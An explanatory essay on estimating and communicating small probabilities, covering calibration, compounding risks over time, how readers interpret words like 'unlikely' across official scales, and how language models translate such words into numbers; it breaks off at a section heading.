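# Small Probabilities: Estimating Rare Outcomes, Putting Them into Words, and Deciding When to Take Precautions

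## What a small probability says and what makes it calibrated

A small probability, here anything under 10 percent, means that an outcome will most likely not happen. One example is a crash on the next car trip. The AAA Foundation's *American Driving Survey 2022* estimates that American drivers made 227 billion trips in 2022, and police reported 5.93 million crashes that year, according to *Quick Facts 2024* from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. That is about one crash for every 38,000 trips. Even so, 91.3 percent of adults in front seats wore a belt in the roadside count described in NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026).

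That is consistent, because whether to wear a belt depends on how bad a crash would be and how little trouble the belt is, as well as on how likely a crash is. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, uses an umbrella to separate the probability from the decision. Carrying it on a dry day causes a walker 1 unit of annoyance and walking in the rain without it causes 3, so the walker should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 25 percent. Someone who minds getting soaked nine times as much as carrying the umbrella on a dry day should take it whenever the chance is above 10 percent. Both can use the same forecast, and the forecaster doesn't need to know anything about either of them.

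### Frequencies and degrees of belief

"There is a 5 percent chance" can mean that, among many cases of the same kind, the outcome occurs in about 5 of every 100. This meaning, called long-run frequency, suits dice, road deaths and flooded basements. The phrase can also express a person's confidence in the outcome, in this case 0.05 on a scale from 0 (certain it will not happen) to 1 (certain it will). Philosophers distinguish further meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) also discusses how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, and it treats frequency as one of several accounts of physical chance.

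Some events, such as a particular election or the first launch of a new rocket, happen only once, so their probability can't be a frequency over repeated trials. A person can still be more or less sure of the outcome beforehand. A probability for a one-off event therefore expresses a degree of belief, even when the person based it on how often roughly similar things have happened.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to define how sure a person is of an outcome. A person's degree of belief in the outcome is p if p is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if it happens and nothing otherwise. For example, if a ticket pays 100 dollars if a certain house floods this year, someone who would either buy or sell it for 2 dollars has a degree of belief of 0.02 that the house will flood.

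The betting definition of probability works less well when probabilities are small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the prize divides into only 100 parts, the price of a bet cannot distinguish an impossible outcome from eight heads in a row with a fair coin, which has a chance of about 0.4 percent. Some outcomes would also prevent the bet from being paid. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain held a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual solution is to ask what price a person regards as fair, whether or not anyone places the bet.

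Treating probabilities as betting prices exposes some inconsistent estimates. Suppose a person gives 5 percent to a flood and 90 percent to no flood. At those prices, the person would sell two tickets for 95 dollars in total, one paying 100 dollars if there is a flood and the other paying 100 dollars if there isn't. Exactly one ticket must pay out, so the person is certain to lose 5 dollars. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability are immune to it. But obeying those rules doesn't make the probabilities accurate. For any house, giving 60 percent to a flood and 40 percent to no flood satisfies them just as well as giving 5 and 95.

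A degree of belief has to be judged against something in the world, and in 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed using frequency. He imagined a person who habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, and asked how confident that person should be about any given yellow toadstool. He answered that the person's confidence should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

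Ramsey's proportion is what forecasters call a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. Someone has to choose which cases count as comparable. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, a figure that Höltgen writes presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who grouped their patients differently would have given her a different number. Höltgen concludes that every probability depends on some method of prediction, even the one-in-six chance of a die roll, which assumes that the die is fair. Philosophers contest that view, but it is hard to dispute that a base rate depends on the group chosen.

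### Writing and comparing small numbers

A 5 percent chance can also be written as 0.05, "1 in 20", or odds of 1 to 19. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, p / (1 − p), which here is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Everyday usage confuses the last two forms. For example, *Your odds of dying from an accidental opioid overdose*, from the US safety nonprofit the National Safety Council, gives its "odds" as "1 in N" figures, which are probabilities. The two values are close when the probability is small, since a probability of 0.01 corresponds to odds of 0.0101, but at 50 percent the odds are 1, twice the probability.

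Ratios show the differences between small probabilities better than subtraction does. Probabilities of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent all sound small, and the lower two are less than one percentage point apart. But among 10,000 people, the three probabilities correspond to 1,000, 100 and 10 cases. Each is ten times the next, just as certainty is ten times 10 percent. Two people who put a risk at 1 percent and 0.1 percent therefore disagree a good deal more than two who put it at 51 and 50 percent.

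Ratios are the right way to compare beliefs, but they can mislead about how much a precaution achieves. Cutting a risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent removes nine-tenths of it, and cutting a risk from 51 percent to 50.1 percent removes less than a fiftieth, yet each cut spares 90 people in 10,000.

A familiar risk makes each step easier to grasp. The figures below are the National Safety Council's estimates of the chance that a person in the United States will eventually die of each cause, based on federal mortality data for 2024.

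| Order of magnitude | Cause of death | Lifetime risk | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Cancer | 1 in 7 | 14 |
| 1 percent | Motor-vehicle crash | 1 in 101 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 percent | Drowning | 1 in 1,025 | 0.098 |
| 0.01 percent | Accidental gun discharge | 1 in 9,567 | 0.010 |

These figures are averages over the whole population, so one person's risk may be higher or lower. Someone who never goes near water, for example, is less likely to drown than average. The National Safety Council's *Odds of Dying* gives no figure for causes with fewer than 20 deaths in a year, because the odds would vary widely from year to year. Lightning was one of those causes in 2024.

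Even with plenty of data, the estimate depends on how the event is defined. The "one for every 38,000 trips" above counts crashes, but a crash often involves more than one driver. According to a National Safety Council table, police-reported crashes involved 10.9 million drivers in 2024, and the total rises to 23.3 million when unreported crashes are included. Dividing those counts by the number of trips in 2022 gives a driver a chance of roughly 1 in 21,000 or 1 in 10,000 per trip. The highest of the three figures is almost four times the lowest, but none is wrong, because they measure different things.

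### Calibration

A person's probabilities are calibrated when about 5 percent of the events they give a 5 percent chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses the example of weather forecasts, which are calibrated if it rains on 60 percent of the days given a 60 percent chance of rain. A single event can't show whether someone's probabilities are calibrated. It is surprising when a house given a 1 percent chance of flooding floods, but about one in a hundred such houses should flood if the probabilities are calibrated.

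Suppose that for every house on ten streets of 100 houses, Ada and Ben each state the chance that its basement will flood in the coming year.

| Street | Ada says | Ben says | Basements flooded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 1% | 2 |
| 3 | 5% | 1% | 1 |
| 4 | 5% | 1% | 1 |
| 5 | 5% | 1% | 1 |
| 6 | 5% | 9% | 8 |
| 7 | 5% | 9% | 10 |
| 8 | 5% | 9% | 9 |
| 9 | 5% | 9% | 7 |
| 10 | 5% | 9% | 11 |

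Ada gave each of 1,000 houses a 5 percent chance of flooding, and 50 of them, or 5 percent, flooded. Ben gave 1 percent to 500 of the same houses, of which 5 flooded, and 9 percent to the other 500, of which 45 flooded. Both are perfectly calibrated, although they disagree about every house. A neighbour who gave every house 1 percent would have expected 10 floods instead of 50, an estimate too low by a factor of five.

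Checking calibration requires grouping cases by the probability stated. Höltgen starts from a looser definition, in which the stated probabilities only have to add up to the number of events. Ada's and Ben's forecasts both add up to 50, but so would those of someone who mixed up Ben's streets and gave 9 percent to the dry ones and 1 percent to the wet ones. Grouping shows the mistake, because only 1 percent of the houses given 9 percent flooded. Höltgen therefore asks for the total probability to match the number of events within each set of cases that matters for a decision.

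Ada gives each of the thousand houses the same forecast, the base rate. This correctly predicts how many basements will flood but doesn't help identify which ones. Suppose a flood barrier is worth its price to any household whose risk is above 6 percent. No household would buy one based on Ada's forecast, but households on streets 6 to 10 would based on Ben's, which would put barriers at 45 of the 50 houses that flood. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, make the general point that a forecaster who always reports the overall frequency can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless to anyone who has to act differently in different cases.

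Statisticians call the ability to separate likely cases from unlikely ones resolution. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes calibration and resolution for an experiment in which people judged whether cells were blasts, a type of immature cell. Half of the cells were blasts, so answering 50 percent every time gives perfect calibration but a resolution of 0, on a scale that runs up to 0.25. The maximum resolution is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so for the basements it is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Ben's resolution is the average squared distance between his groups' flood rates and the overall 5 percent, which comes to 0.0016, about 3 percent of the maximum. His forecasts are useful, but he still mostly doesn't know which houses will flood, as is normal for anyone who forecasts rare events.

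Judging forecasters by calibration alone can favor the worse one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1 percent is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5 percent to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners wins, which is 20 percent rather than the forecast 10, so the second forecaster looks worse calibrated despite having given far more information about who would win. This is partly because the sample is so small that a single success determines the measured calibration.

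In real forecasts too, the better calibrated forecast is not always the better one. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compares the calibration slopes of a statistical model and the betting market for Italian football matches. A slope of 1 means that the stated probabilities can be taken at face value. The model's slope was 0.995 and the market's was 1.103, which suggests that the market's probabilities were slightly too moderate. The market's forecasts were still better overall because they separated the outcomes more sharply. A forecast that repeated the base rate for every match had a very small calibration error but almost no ability to tell one match from another.

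### The period a probability covers

A small chance that comes round every year does not stay small. Let the yearly chance be p. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one occurrence is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The standard example is the "100-year flood" on American flood maps, a flood that a river has a 1 percent chance of equalling or exceeding in any given year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of avoiding one is 0.99^30, or about 0.74, which leaves a 26 percent chance of at least one such flood. FEMA's glossary of flood zones and the US Geological Survey's explainer *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* both include that figure. Adding 1 percent thirty times gives 30 percent, which is too high because it counts futures with two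 or more floods more than once.

| Yearly chance | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |

A 100-year flood may not occur in a given century, because "100 years" is the average gap between such floods. USGS notes that in a thousand-year record, some gaps might be 15 years or shorter and others 150 or longer. The agency now encourages people to state the yearly chance as a percentage instead.

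The formula assumes that p stays the same and that one year's outcome does not affect the next year's. The first assumption can fail for river floods, because paving, new dams and a changing climate alter the yearly chance. If that chance rose from 1 to 2 percent halfway through the mortgage, the 30-year probability would be 1 − (0.99^15 × 0.98^15), or about 36 percent.

When the total risk is small, multiplying a yearly risk by the number of years gives nearly the right risk for the whole period. The National Safety Council calculates lifetime risks this way, using a life expectancy of 79.0 years, so a 1 in 6,657 chance of dying from an accidental opioid overdose in 2024 becomes 1 in 84 over a lifetime. The exact formula gives 1 in 85. By the same method, the lifetime risk of 1 in 101 for motor-vehicle crashes corresponds to about 1 in 8,000 per year. Two people who call that risk "about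 1 percent" and "about 0.01 percent" may therefore agree, if the first means over a lifetime and the second means per year. The exact formula can also convert a longer-term risk to a yearly one, so a 10 percent chance of something happening within 30 years, spread evenly, is about 0.35 percent a year, or 1 in 285.

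## Translating words such as "unlikely" into numbers

In March 1951, American intelligence officials told policymakers that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials, what odds they had in mind. Kent said he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was taken aback, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean that an attack was much less likely.

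Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording the same question. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from about 20 percent to about 80 percent. They had worked on the text together without noticing that they disagreed about whether an attack was more likely than not.

A likelihood word here means any word or phrase that expresses a probability, such as "serious possibility." People often prefer these words to numbers because a number can look more exact than the evidence allows. But two people can agree on a likelihood word while disagreeing about how probable the event is.

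### Kent's scale and the "poets"

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, tried to give the words fixed meanings. They first assigned a number to each of 11 phrases, but gave up because their evidence didn't justify such fine distinctions and no reader would have noticed them. Then they started from the numbers and kept only five levels.

| Kent's phrase | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
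| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent accepted "unlikely" and "improbable" as synonyms for "probably not". If analysts wrote that Castro was "unlikely" to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane before November 1965, they meant there was about a 25 percent chance he would try. If they were "almost certain" he would not, there was still a chance of perhaps 5 percent. These figures differ a little from those in Kent's chart, which has no phrase for a 15 percent chance.

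He left "possible" off the scale. Analysts were to use it only for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they couldn't estimate. They were never to modify it, which ruled out "barely possible" and "distinct possibility" as well as the phrase that had caused the trouble in 1951.

Some colleagues liked the chart and pasted it on their office walls, and others laughed at it. Kent called his most serious opponents the "poets". One of them argued that artificial definitions give language a bogus precision, and that phrases like "may well" are useful for suggesting odds when nobody has the evidence to state them. Kent thought this was fudging. But he agreed with the poets that many readers are poets too, and will miss a carefully defined meaning however hard the writer works at it. He dropped the idea of printing the chart in the back of every estimate.

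The resistance has lasted. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, calls the scale that American analysts use today "restrictive and cumbersome". The writer says that analysts are "quite unlikely" to consult it and adds in brackets that this means less than 30 percent of the time, which supports Kent's case for attaching numbers to such words.

### What people take the words to mean

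*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, reports David Wark's survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. Only one of the 303 thought that no number suited any of the expressions, whereas the poets' view implies that people would refuse to give numbers or answer at random. People who disliked the whole idea may not have replied, however. The most common figure for "unlikely" was 20 percent, and 80 percent of the analysts answered within ten points of it. The analysts were still divided over "serious possibility", for which their most common answer was 60 percent but only about half came within ten points of that.

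Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, brought together 20 studies of 52 expressions. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the average probability assigned differed only modestly between studies. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves an expression's distance from the nearer end of the scale, so if "unlikely" means 20 percent, "very unlikely" means about 10 percent.

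The average number people attach to "unlikely" can be similar across studies and still be a poor guide to what any one reader understands. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked more than 800 members of the public, mostly Australians, what likelihood words meant to them. The mean for "unlikely" was 22 percent, close to the 20 percent Wark found half a century earlier. But when the same pool of people read "unlikely" and "very unlikely" in sentences from intelligence reports, the standard deviation of their estimates was about 21 percentage points for each phrase.

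This matters most for small probabilities. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used answers from about 340 Americans to find the range of numbers that best fits each phrase. The range for "very unlikely" was 0 to 15 percent. A 2 percent chance falls within that range, but a reader who thinks of a typical "very unlikely" event will imagine a chance near 10 percent, about five times too high.

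Stronger phrases help somewhat. In an informal survey of 123 people, reported on the University of Illinois page *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half put "highly unlikely" at 5 to 10 percent and "almost no chance" at 1 to 5 percent. The respondents were one researcher's social media contacts, so they may have been more comfortable with numbers than most people.

The surveys measure small probabilities only coarsely. Wark offered answers in steps of ten, so nobody could choose 3 percent. People also round when they can choose any percentage. Adam Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz in which over 5,000 people gave percentages for 19 phrases. More than half of the answers were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten will give any chance below 10 percent as either 0 or 10 percent.

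"Possible" was the clear exception to the agreement that Mosteller and Youtz found. The average probability people assigned to it ranged from 27 to 55 percent across nine studies. Spedden and Ryan (1992), in *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications*, show why an average is the wrong summary. They asked 76 graduate students how likely a chemical was to cause cancer in humans if scientists had classified it as a "possible human carcinogen". The mean was 43 percent, but only three students gave an answer between 31 and 49. About a third answered 50, the most common answer, and many of the others answered far below 50.

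Kent had described the two meanings behind this split. "Possible" can mean only that the chance isn't zero, or it can mean that the chance is low. A third group apparently hears "it could go either way" and answers 50. Writers add to the confusion by using the word for outcomes they think improbable. Experimenters showed people how long a batch of batteries had lasted and asked them to complete the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last … hours". People tended to pick times near the top of the range, which had only a 5 to 10 percent chance.

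### How the event and the wording change the number

Readers also adjust a word to fit what they already know about the event. In an experiment by Pepper and Prytulak, cited by Spedden and Ryan, the number people attached to a frequency word depended strongly on how common the event was in general. "Frequent" earthquakes are much rarer than "frequent" rain. Spedden and Ryan expected likelihood words to behave the same way, with "probable" meaning a lower number for a rare kind of event. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* also lists the perceived base rate as a partial explanation for the effect of context.

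Adjusting for the base rate can be sensible. A neighbour who says that a flood is "unlikely" may mean 10 percent for a house on a riverbank and 0.1 percent for one on a hill. But if the writer already considered the base rate when choosing the word, a reader who adjusts for it counts it twice.

The number a reader attaches to a word can also depend on how bad the outcome would be. Wintle and colleagues note that the same word may suggest different numbers for the probability of infection and the probability of death, and they cite work by Harris and Corner on this "severity effect". The effect is hard to study because the worst outcomes are usually also the rarest, so an experimenter has to vary severity while holding the base rate fixed. For anyone making a decision, the danger is again double counting. A terrible outcome justifies more caution at the same probability, but a reader who also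 raises the probability because the outcome is terrible counts its severity twice.

The subject matter can change how people interpret these words a lot. When Wintle and colleagues' participants read "unlikely" in intelligence reports, their mean estimate was 29 percent. In an earlier experiment by Budescu and colleagues, which used sentences about climate change, the mean was 44 percent for "unlikely" and only 54 percent for "likely". The two experiments also presented the official definitions differently, so the topic may not account for the whole gap.

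In Wintle and colleagues' data, estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" varied considerably more than those for "likely" and "very likely", with standard deviations of about 21 points against 13. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* that people generally place negative words further from 50 percent than their positive counterparts. In the averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 85 percent, whereas exact opposites would add up to 100.

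Suppose a reader takes "likely" to mean 70 percent and "unlikely" to mean 15 percent. If an engineer writes that a rocket is unlikely to fail, the reader infers a 15 percent chance of failure. If the engineer writes instead that the rocket is likely to succeed, the reader infers a 30 percent chance of failure, although the engineer may have meant the same thing both times.

Wording can change decisions even when it doesn't change the probability people infer. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read either that there was "some possibility" a medical treatment would work or that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group gave the two phrases the same probability, but almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment when they read the first. "Some possibility" draws attention to reasons why the treatment might work, and "quite uncertain" to reasons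 why it might not. Kent also worried about this, writing in a footnote that a 30 percent chance of something important deserves attention, but that an analyst who calls it "unlikely" will probably sound more dismissive than intended.

### Three official scales

Several organizations now publish numbers for their likelihood words. American intelligence analysts follow ICD 203, a directive titled *Analytic Standards* (2015) from ODNI, the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale. British intelligence analysts use the "probability yardstick" in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). The table gives the words on each scale whose ranges lie wholly below 50 percent.

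| Word | US intelligence | IPCC | UK intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | – | under 1% | – |
| Remote, almost no chance | 1–5% | – | above 0 to about 5% ("remote chance") |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | under 10% | – |
| Highly unlikely | – | – | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | under 33% | about 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | – | – | about 40% to under 50% |

A 15 percent chance is "very unlikely" to an American analyst, "highly unlikely" to a British one and "unlikely" to the IPCC. A 2 percent chance is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale but "remote" on the American one. A reader who assumes that "very unlikely" means the same thing on both scales can therefore overestimate or underestimate the intended probability.

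The IPCC's ranges also overlap. "Unlikely" covers everything below 33 percent, including chances that count as "very unlikely" or "exceptionally unlikely", and Wintle and colleagues point out that few readers would guess this. The American ranges have no overlaps or gaps, but the British ones have gaps, so an analyst who arrives at 7 percent must choose between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely".

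None of the three scales distinguishes between probabilities below 1 percent. The American scale stops at 1 percent. On the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely" applies equally to 1 in 150 and 1 in a million. It would describe both an American's lifetime risk of drowning, about 1 in 1,000, and the risk of dying from an accidental gun discharge, about 1 in 10,000. Inventing a stronger phrase probably wouldn't solve this, because Mosteller and Youtz found that the numbers people gave even for "impossible" and "never" averaged 1 percent. No ordinary word reliably conveys a risk of 1 in 10,000 to within a factor of ten.

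ODNI also separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgment, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. For example, a person can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. "We have low confidence that he will attack" could mean either that an attack is unlikely or that the evidence is weak, so ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

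Committees wrote most such scales without testing them on readers. Ho and colleagues instead built a scale for climate science from Americans' own readings of four phrases. They set each boundary where people would be equally likely to use either of two neighbouring phrases, then checked the ranges against answers from Britain and Australia. Between 41 and 50 percent of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 25 to 27 percent for the IPCC's, even though the participants could look up the IPCC's definitions. At least half of the answers still fell outside the new ranges.

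PHIA drew on academic research to choose words that would match an average reader's understanding, but individual readers may still interpret them differently. In Kucharski's quiz, answers varied more for "realistic possibility", one of PHIA's terms, than for any of the other 18 phrases.

### Printing the number beside the word

A published scale is useful only if readers look at it. Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people eight sentences from American intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and asked for their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability that the writer meant. One group saw only the sentences. A second could click a link to the official ICD 203 table, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in the text, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

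Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by how much it overlapped with the official range. For example, a reader might think "very unlikely" means 1 to 15 percent, when the official range is 5 to 20. The ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) and together span 19 (1 to 20), so the score is 10/19, or 53 percent.

The average score was 32 percent with no guidance, 39 with the link, 40 with the hovering text and 66 with the range in brackets. The link and the hovering text helped little, partly because fewer than half of the people offered them ever used them. Those who did scored somewhat higher, at 44 and 49 percent, but still well below the group that saw the range in brackets.

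Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this scoring penalizes people for being more precise than the scale. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 75 percent is within the official range of 55 to 80, yet scores only 60. They instead calculated what share of the reader's own range lies inside the official one. That reader now scores 100, and the one who said 1 to 15 percent for "very unlikely" scores 10/14, or 71. They also discarded answers in which the minimum exceeded the maximum, which Wintle and colleagues had rearranged.

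| What readers saw | Wintle and colleagues | Mandel and Irwin |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Every score rose, but brackets still scored far higher than anything else, so the main finding doesn't depend on the choice of measure. "Unlikely" was also the worst understood of the four phrases under both measures. It is a little surprising that the bracketed scores weren't higher. Wintle and colleagues counted 18 percent of best estimates in that group as outside the range printed in the same sentence, so some people evidently stuck with their own sense of the word, or perhaps with their own opinion about the event.

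When a report says "an attack is likely (55–80%)", the bracketed numbers define the word "likely", but Mandel and Irwin warn that a reader may take them for the analyst's own range for this particular attack. The analyst might think the probability is 75 to 85 percent, which straddles two of the official bands. Mandel and Irwin suggest that organizations could drop the words and give only the analyst's range. They later ran an experiment with 1,202 people and a NATO scale, in which numerical ranges, with or without words, produced better agreement than words alone.

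Analysts may mind using numbers less than they expect. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers to its judgments from 2004 to 2011, writing for example that a war in the next six months was "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members resisted at first because they feared the numbers would look scientifically calculated, but they got used to the practice. The head of the trial reported that people paid more attention to the judgments.

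### Likelihood words from language models

Language models now answer questions about medical side effects and investments, and they usually express uncertainty in words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 likelihood words into numbers from 0 to 100, repeating each question ten times. They compared the results with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz.

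On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and closely matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave every other word a higher number than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 percent for the models and 37 for people. The increase seemed about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, a difference Petridis and colleagues call suggestive. It was of borderline statistical significance, and was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers.

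If a model chooses its words by the same mapping, a person who reads "side effects are unlikely" will infer a lower probability than the model would have given as a number. The size of this error is uncertain, because the human averages come from studies published by 1990 and people's usage may have changed since.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word represents. GPT-5.5, the most consistent of the 19, was off from the starting number by 4.5 points on average. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, was off by 27 points, more than if it had answered 50 every time. An error of 4.5 points is harmless for a probability near one half, but adding that much to a 2 percent chance would more than triple it.

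These tests used words in isolation. In a sentence, a model's own beliefs can affect the number it gives. Belem and colleagues, cited by Petridis and colleagues, asked models what probability a speaker's words conveyed. The models gave higher numbers for statements they judged true than for those they judged false, and the difference was much larger than in people.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared human readings of likelihood words with scores for the older model GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o answer science questions using such words, then fitted a score to each word so that the scores would best predict which answers were correct. They did not ask GPT-4o what the words meant. People gave "very likely" 0.85 and "likely" 0.66, while the fitted scores for GPT-4o were 0.36 and 0.

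The low scores therefore show that "very likely" was a poor sign that GPT-4o's answer was right, not that the model takes the phrase to mean 36 percent. A score of 0 for "likely" isn't believable as a success rate, since it would mean that every answer hedged that way was wrong. Still, a table of what people mean by a word doesn't show how often a model is right when it uses that word. Finding that out requires testing the model's calibration by checking its answers.

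### Reading someone else's word

An IPCC report from the 2000s described a large, abrupt change in the Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents, as "very unlikely" during the 21st century. A reader can turn that phrase into a number by following these steps.

1. Pin down the event and the period. The sentence is about a large and abrupt change before 2100, so it implies nothing about a gradual weakening of the currents or about the 22nd century.
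2. Look for the writer's scale. For the IPCC, "very unlikely" means under 10 percent. From an American intelligence analyst it would mean 5 to 20. If there is no scale, 0 to 15 percent is a reasonable reading, but it is better to ask the writer for a number, as the State Department's chairman asked Kent. Several reviews have found that individuals use these words fairly consistently, even though they differ from one another.
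3. Check which stronger word the writer passed over. The IPCC could have written "exceptionally unlikely", for chances under 1 percent. That it didn't suggests a figure between 1 and 10 percent, though its definitions don't guarantee this.
4. Convert the figure to the period that matters. Spread evenly over 100 years, which is a doubtful assumption in a warming climate, a total chance of 1 to 10 percent is between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 950 per year.
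5. Keep the whole range. If a coastal planner would make the same decision at 1 percent and at 10, the word was precise enough. If not, the planner needs a better estimate, and taking the midpoint of the range won't supply one.

### Writing a sentence that others can read

Suppose a homeowner thinks there is about a 3 percent chance that water will get into the basement in the next 12 months, and writes to the co-owner, "We believe a serious flood is unlikely."

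The homeowner should first replace "unlikely" with "about 3 percent", because the other owner will probably take "unlikely" to mean something like 20 percent. "Very unlikely" would still suggest about 10 percent. The homeowner can add "3 in 100" for a reader who finds that easier to picture.

"We believe" should also be dropped, because a second hedge makes the first one harder to interpret. Kent noticed that if "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 percent, a strict reader of "we believe it is likely" would multiply them and get 56 percent. Duan and colleagues, however, cite evidence that listeners tend to average several likelihood words in one statement.

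"Serious flood" needs a definition that both owners could check afterwards, such as water covering any part of the basement floor. The estimate also needs a time period, because a 3 percent chance each year comes to about 26 percent over ten years.

The revised sentence reads, "There is about a 3 percent chance (3 in 100) that water will cover any part of the basement floor in the next 12 months." If the homeowner wants to keep a word for readers who skim, they should put their own number beside it, as in "very unlikely (about 3 percent)", rather than a range copied from an official scale.

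The quality of the evidence belongs in a second sentence, such as "This is based on ten years of records for our street, and 1 percent or 6 percent would not surprise me." Any advice, for example on whether to buy a flood barrier, belongs in a third sentence, so that the other owner can accept the probability and still disagree about the barrier.

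## Estimating a probability below 10 percent

The homeowner's 3 percent came from ten years of records for one street. Counting past cases is usually a forecaster's best first step, because it can be done without a theory of why basements flood. When there are too few cases to count, a forecaster can break the event into steps or extrapolate from smaller events of the same kind. Any of these calculations can contain a mistake, and for very small probabilities the chance of a mistake can matter more than the calculated figure.

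### Counting past cases

To get a base rate, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that count as comparable. In the earlier basement example, a house on street 6 belongs to a class of 1,000 houses, of which 5 percent flooded. It also belongs to the 500 houses on streets 6 to 10, of which 9 percent flooded. The narrower class gives a better estimate here because its houses are more like this one and it still includes plenty of flooded houses.

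Narrowing the class further soon stops helping. Street 1 had no floods, but its houses may still be at risk. If each of 100 houses has a 1 percent risk, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them floods in a given year. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of floods, not the number of houses. Five floods among 500 houses suggest a risk of 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent. The interval is this narrow only if houses flood independently, and a river that bursts its banks can flood a whole street at once.

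Sometimes two reference classes are equally defensible. Geomagnetic storms are disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that follow eruptions on the Sun, and one blacked out Québec in 1989. Jeffrey Love of the US Geological Survey used records from the early 1900s onward to estimate that a storm that strong comes about once every four solar cycles, or roughly every 44 years. *The Chance of Storms Just Doubled* (Space Weather Archive, 2021) reports that records from the 1950s onward had suggested half that rate. The yearly chance is therefore about 2.3 percent or 1.1 percent, depending on where the record starts. The longer record contains more big storms, but the shorter one has more consistent measurements.

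A forecaster with no good reason to prefer one reference class over another should keep both rates and treat the gap between them as part of the uncertainty. Choosing the class before working out its rate also helps, because anyone who tries several first can easily settle on the one that gives the answer they wanted.

Counting past cases doesn't work when none of them seems comparable, as some researchers say of human extinction caused by AI. It also works poorly when there are comparable cases but the event has never happened in any of them.

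### When the event has never happened

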